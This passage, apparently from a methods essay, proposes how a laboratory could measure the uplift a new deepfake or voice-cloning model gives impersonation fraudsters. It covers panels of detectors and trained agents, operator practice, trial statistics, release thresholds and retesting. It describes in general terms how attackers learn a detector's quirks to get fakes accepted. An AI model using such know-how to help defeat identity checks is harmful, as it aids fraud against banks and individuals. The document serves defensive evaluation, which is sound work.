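| 2 | Someone experienced with such software | 5 person-days | Several photos and ten minutes of video |
| 3 | Team of experts | 25 person-days | Hours of high-quality recordings |

The tiers resemble FIDO's levels, but they describe the attacker as well as the fake. A handover test would separate the expert's work from the layperson's, which FIDO's single level does not do. The Tier 3 team would write instructions and give its finished setup to laypeople, who would have a day to learn it. If the laypeople do about as well as the experts, the attack could spread as soon as someone publishes the setup.

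The tiers also need different kinds of test. At Tier 1, a test with 60 operators in each arm can estimate a success rate and takes a manageable 120 person-days of preparation. The same design at Tier 3, with 60 expert teams in each arm, would take 3,000 person-days. A few expert teams should instead search for any attack that works, as evaluators do under Common Criteria.

Within each tier, the evaluator should report results for each species separately. A live face swap, a converted voice and a speech model working without an operator are different species, even if the same company made the software for all three.

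### The reference panel

| Panel member | What stays fixed | When the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Passive detectors | Software version and threshold | The detector classifies the caller as genuine |
| Active check | Pool of challenges, time limit and threshold | The caller completes the challenges and passes |
| Untrained person who knows the target | Instructions and any warning | The person takes the caller for the target |
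| Trained agent | Training, script and procedure | The agent accepts the caller's identity |

The panel needs both people and software because different fakes are hard for each to detect. In *BabelFake* (2026), people judged the output of two face-swap programs, CanonSwap and InSwapper, to be real half the time. The best detectors had average AUCs of 0.77 and 0.72 against the same programs, so they picked up some evidence that people missed.

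The evaluation also needs several passive detectors. FaceFusion ran a version of InSwapper in the Brno experiment, where one detector reached an AUC of 0.910 while the performers sat still. The two studies used different footage and detectors, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.910 is weak evidence about InSwapper. But an evaluator who relied on a single detector could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a generator.

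The evaluator should use a varied group of genuine callers to set all thresholds before seeing any attacks. Firc and colleagues set theirs in advance but calibrated them on recordings of just one person, which may have contributed to the system's high rate of rejecting genuine callers. A reasonable starting point is to let each detector reject 5% of genuine callers, the limit DHS used in 2025. Human judges should all receive the same instructions and warnings, because these affect how readily they reject a caller, as a threshold does for a detector.

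A pilot with existing tools should then check that the panel is neither too easy nor too hard to fool. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the task, so AI had little room to help. The same could happen with untrained listeners. If existing clones already deceive 95% of them, a perfect voice can add only 5 percentage points. The paper recommends measuring success at several stages of a task. In a call, evaluators could record separately whether the judge thinks the caller is human, recognises them as the target, stays to hear the request and agrees to it.

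Only the trained agent on the panel would normally be able to call back, so the evaluator should record the agent's decision just before any callback.

### Adapting to the panel

Real attackers study a defence and change their methods, so operators should be able to practise. But if they can practise against the whole panel without limit, they may learn only the quirks of its detectors. A compromise, suggested by the contest Yi and colleagues describe, is for the laboratory to give operators one detector and a set of sample challenges to practise on, and keep the rest of the panel for the final test. If 40% of an operator's fakes pass the practice detector and only 5% pass the hidden ones, the operator has mostly learned to beat the practice detector.

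The preparation time in the tier table includes this practice, and both arms must get the same amount. Otherwise the evaluator could credit the model with the results of extra work. The evaluator should also decide how much of the detector's output the operators see. They learn far more from an exact score after every attempt than from only an accept or reject decision. Draft ISO/IEC 25456 requires a laboratory to describe the output its product makes available. A capability report should likewise describe the output the panel makes available and state the number of practice attempts.

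Operators may know that the active check will ask for hand gestures or unusual sounds, but the exact challenges should stay secret until the call. The server can draw them from a sealed pool, with the same mix for both study arms. A laboratory can keep them secret longer than a bank could, because it controls participation and can retire challenges after each trial.

### Running the sessions

The laboratory should randomly assign whole teams of operators to the two arms, because operators who work together will share tricks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in a control group may use AI tools at home, especially if there is a bonus for doing well. In an impersonation evaluation, someone in the existing-tools arm might try the new model. Laboratory computers that record which software is running would reduce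 this risk, but not if the model is already public and operators practise with it in the evening.

Judges should receive calls from both arms and from genuine callers in random order. Some genuine calls should involve an urgent request or a bad line, because Ho and colleagues argue that legitimate and fraudulent scenarios should look alike on the surface. The genuine calls also provide a check on the trial itself. A new generator doesn't change these calls, so if judges start rejecting more of them halfway through, they have probably become more suspicious.

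Everyone whose face or voice the operators imitate must consent, and should be able to withdraw and have the copies deleted. Judges must also consent to a study that may involve deception. The laboratory can give them invented passwords and accounts to protect, as in the ViKing study, and should leave out stories about relatives in danger. Judges who know that some calls are fake will be more alert than most people at home, so the report should state what they knew. The targets should vary in age, gender and skin tone.

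An evaluation should count every attempt the operator starts, including the bad fakes that FIDO would discard and the timed-out sessions that Firc and colleagues left out.

### What to measure

| Result | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accept rate for the worst species | Share of attempts that succeed, for the most successful species in each arm |
| Genuine rejection | Share of genuine callers rejected at the same threshold or under the same instructions |
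| Delay | Time from the end of a question or instruction to the response, including the operator and the channel |
| Time to first repeatable success | Person-days until a setup succeeds in at least 3 of 10 fresh attempts |
| Fall in attack rating | Lowest rating of a working attack with existing tools, minus the lowest with the new model |

Reporting the worst species follows ISO, but it can show uplift where none exists if one arm tries more species than the other. Suppose ten ways of using a new model all have a true success rate of 4%, and the laboratory tries each 150 times. By luck alone, the best of the ten will typically score 6% or 7%. The model would then look more dangerous than a single existing tool that also has a true rate of 4%. The laboratory can avoid this by using a first round to find the most successful species in each arm and a second round of fresh attempts to estimate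 their rates.

Draft ISO/IEC 25456 requires two successes. That threshold suits a search for weaknesses, but it is a poor one for comparing how quickly teams succeed with two different generators. Under the rule in the table, a setup that works 5% of the time would qualify in about 1% of trials, while one that works half the time would qualify in about 95%. Teams that never qualify should stay in the results as "more than 25 days", because leaving them out would make the generator look faster.

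The attack rating captures changes in the work an attack takes, even when its success rate stays the same. In the packaged-tool example from the draft standard's scoring scheme, the rating fell from 23 to 6, an uplift of 17 points. Most of the fall between two generators will come from time, expertise and equipment, because the criteria for access to the product and knowledge of it apply equally to both. The rating won't reflect a drop in the speech a model needs from an hour to ten seconds, because the draft treats any ordinary voice recording as easy to get. The report should therefore also give the smallest amount of material each tool needed to succeed.

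### A worked example

Suppose laypeople try to get past trained agents with one species of fake. With the new model, 18 of 300 attempts succeed, or 6%. With existing tools, 6 of 300 succeed, or 2%. The uplift is 4 percentage points. If every attempt is independent, its standard error is

SE = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 300 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 300) ≈ 1.6 points,

and the 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.6, or about 0.9 to 7.1 points. The model seems to help.

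But 300 attempts in each arm probably don't come from 300 people. Suppose each arm has 60 operators who make five attempts each. Some are good actors and others are hopeless, so attempts by the same person tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2.

The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, or about 1.5, because the 300 attempts contain only as much information as 136 independent ones. The interval widens to about −0.6 to 8.6 points, which includes zero, so the data no longer clearly show that the model helps.

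If the true rates are 2% and 6%, a trial with five attempts per operator would need about 164 operators in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one attempt per operator, it would need about 373 operators in each arm but fewer than half as many calls. Which design is cheaper depends on the cost of recruiting and training operators relative to the cost of running calls.

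The same 60 operators could instead use both sets of tools in random order, so that a good actor improves the results for both. If one person's attempts were as strongly correlated across the two sets as within each, the interval would shrink to about 1.1 to 6.9 points. But operators would use what they learned about the panel with the first set when they switched to the second.

The laboratory doesn't know the correlation beforehand, but it needn't assume one, because it can redraw people at random from the results, as the Brno researchers did. The FIDO Alliance uses this method for false rejections, redrawing each person's attempts as well, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. Judges and targets can create the same problem as operators, for instance if one gullible agent handles a third of the calls, so the analysis should allow for them too.

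The same result can also sound much more dramatic as a ratio, since 6% is three times 2%. Evaluators in other fields often report such ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including one with ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is also a ratio of three, so a report should always give both rates.

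The results should include operator time per success, because neither the difference nor the ratio accounts for labour. An attacker needs an average of 50 attempts per success at a 2% success rate, and about 17 at 6%. If each attempt takes ten minutes of an operator's time, the time per success falls from 8.3 hours to 2.8. A speech model that needs no operator could be far more dangerous than existing tools even with the same success rate, because a scammer could run hundreds of calls at once.

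### Deciding what result would matter

The developer should decide what to do about each possible result before the trial begins, when there is no launch date to protect. Suppose it decides that an uplift of 5 points at Tier 1 would rule out publishing the model's weights. The interval of −0.6 to 8.6 neither shows that the model helps attackers nor rules out an uplift of 5 points, so the decision to publish depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must prove.

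*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. By that standard, the worked example would fail to show uplift even if all 300 attempts in each arm were independent, because the interval would run from about −0.5 to 8.5 points. Such a strict threshold makes sense for a researcher who wants to avoid reporting a false effect, but missing a real effect may be the more serious mistake in a release decision.

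A developer can't take back published weights, so before releasing them it should have to show that the upper end of the interval is below its limit. For a hosted model, it could start with limited access while it runs a larger trial. Small trials that find "no significant uplift" deserve particular caution. The framework on weapons risks lists one laboratory trial that found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants, and a trial that small could easily miss a large effect.

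Some results should lead to action whatever the success rate. One is a successful handover, in which laypeople repeat an attack that used to need a team of experts. Another is a working attack on a defence that banks rely on. The laboratory should report such an attack to the banks before publishing anything.

The five-point limit is only an illustration, and any limit will be a judgement, as FIDO's were. The limit should depend on the harm as well as the rate. A developer might tolerate more uplift against a passive detector that is one of several checks than against the agents who approve bank transfers.

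### Retesting and publishing

Every result should have an expiry date, and six months would be a sensible maximum. ETSI's two years between tests would be too long, since an evaluation that relied on PersonaPlex breaking down in long conversations would have been out of date after about eight months. The laboratory should also retest early if the developer updates the model, if someone releases a version trained to copy voices, or if a new tool makes the model easier to use.

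The public report should give the claim, the model version, the tiers, the kinds of panel member, every success rate with its interval, the rejections of genuine people and the test date. It should also include attacks that worked but needed great effort, even though draft ISO/IEC 25456 lets a developer keep these private. The laboratory should withhold the unused challenges, the hidden detectors' names and scores, the cloned faces and voices, and the instructions for any attack that still works.

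Someone outside the company must still be able to check the withheld material. Under FIDO's arrangement, the laboratory keeps a log of every attempt, with the time, the tester and the expected and actual outcome. It doesn't give the log to the vendor or FIDO, but FIDO can ask to see it if a question arises. The report leaves out the participants' identities. An outside body could inspect a capability evaluation in the same way, including any attempts the laboratory excluded.

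### An ageing panel

One objection to a fixed panel is that it soon goes out of date. Detectors also do much worse outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) found serious limitations in detectors that had been almost perfect on existing datasets, and NIST's *GenAI* page on deepfakes puts the drop in performance from academic tests to real use at 45% to 50%.

This matters less for a comparison than for a certificate. Two generators can meet the same imperfect detector, and the difference between them may still be informative. But the evaluator does have to replace old panel members eventually, and must then find out whether a changed score comes from the generator or from the panel. The remedy is to keep an old generator and an old panel and test every combination, as in this invented example:

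| | 2026 panel | 2027 panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 generator | 6% | 3% |
| 2027 generator | 12% | 6% |

The new generator succeeds twice as often as the old one against either panel, and the new panel stops half of the attacks that used to get through. Testing each year's generator only against that year's panel would not show either change, because the success rate is 6% in both years.

An evaluator can easily keep old detection software but can't keep the human half of the panel unchanged, because agents in 2027 will have heard more fakes than agents in 2026. The evaluator can only recruit new people by the same rules and test both generators on them. Even the old software may rank generators wrongly if a new generator happens to avoid the particular traces the software detects.

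### Good fakes and successful frauds

A more fundamental objection is that fraud doesn't depend much on the quality of the fake. Most of the people who gave ViKing information said they had suspected an AI, and the Hong Kong scammers apparently succeeded with recordings. Good fakes also fail for reasons unrelated to their quality. Ho and colleagues cite an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which failed when the recipient asked a question that only the real executive could answer. A suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan withdrew when the company required the applicant to appear in person.

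The objection is a good reason to include people and whole conversations in the trial instead of scoring clips. The evaluator can also test the objection directly by adding a third arm, in which operators use the same story in their own voices without software. If agents accept 5% of these callers and 6% of those using the new model, the story accounts for most of the acceptances. A developer would learn that better voices add little for that kind of call, and a bank would learn to improve its procedures before buying another detector. The result might be quite different if the person called were a mother who knows her son's voice.

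Even with this arm, the trial covers only one conversation. It leaves out steps like the email that announced the video conference in the Hong Kong case, the research behind a convincing story and the movement of the money afterwards. A general-purpose AI model could help with all of these, so its uplift could be low in the call but higher for the whole fraud.

### A good result mistaken for proof of safety

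Companies will probably also advertise a good result as proof that their model is safe, since vendors already present iBeta's levels as if they were ISO's. The evaluator can make this harder by reporting only rates, with their conditions and an expiry date, and not issuing a pass. Ho and colleagues similarly ask sellers of detectors to state which generators, channels and thresholds were used to support a claim such as "99% accurate".

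A score of zero needs the most explanation, because the true success rate may be higher. If none of the 300 attempts in the worked example had succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or about 2.2% after allowing for the correlation between attempts by the same operator. At 2.2%, a scammer who made 10,000 automated calls would succeed about 220 times.

A summary that states the test conditions and the uncertainty is hard to use as a marketing badge. For the worked example, it might read: "In December 2026, trained agents accepted 6% of phone calls from laypeople using the new model and 2% of those from laypeople using existing tools, a difference of 4 points (95% interval −0.6 to 8.6). The operators had one day to prepare, and the agents knew that some calls would be fake. This result expires in June 2027."
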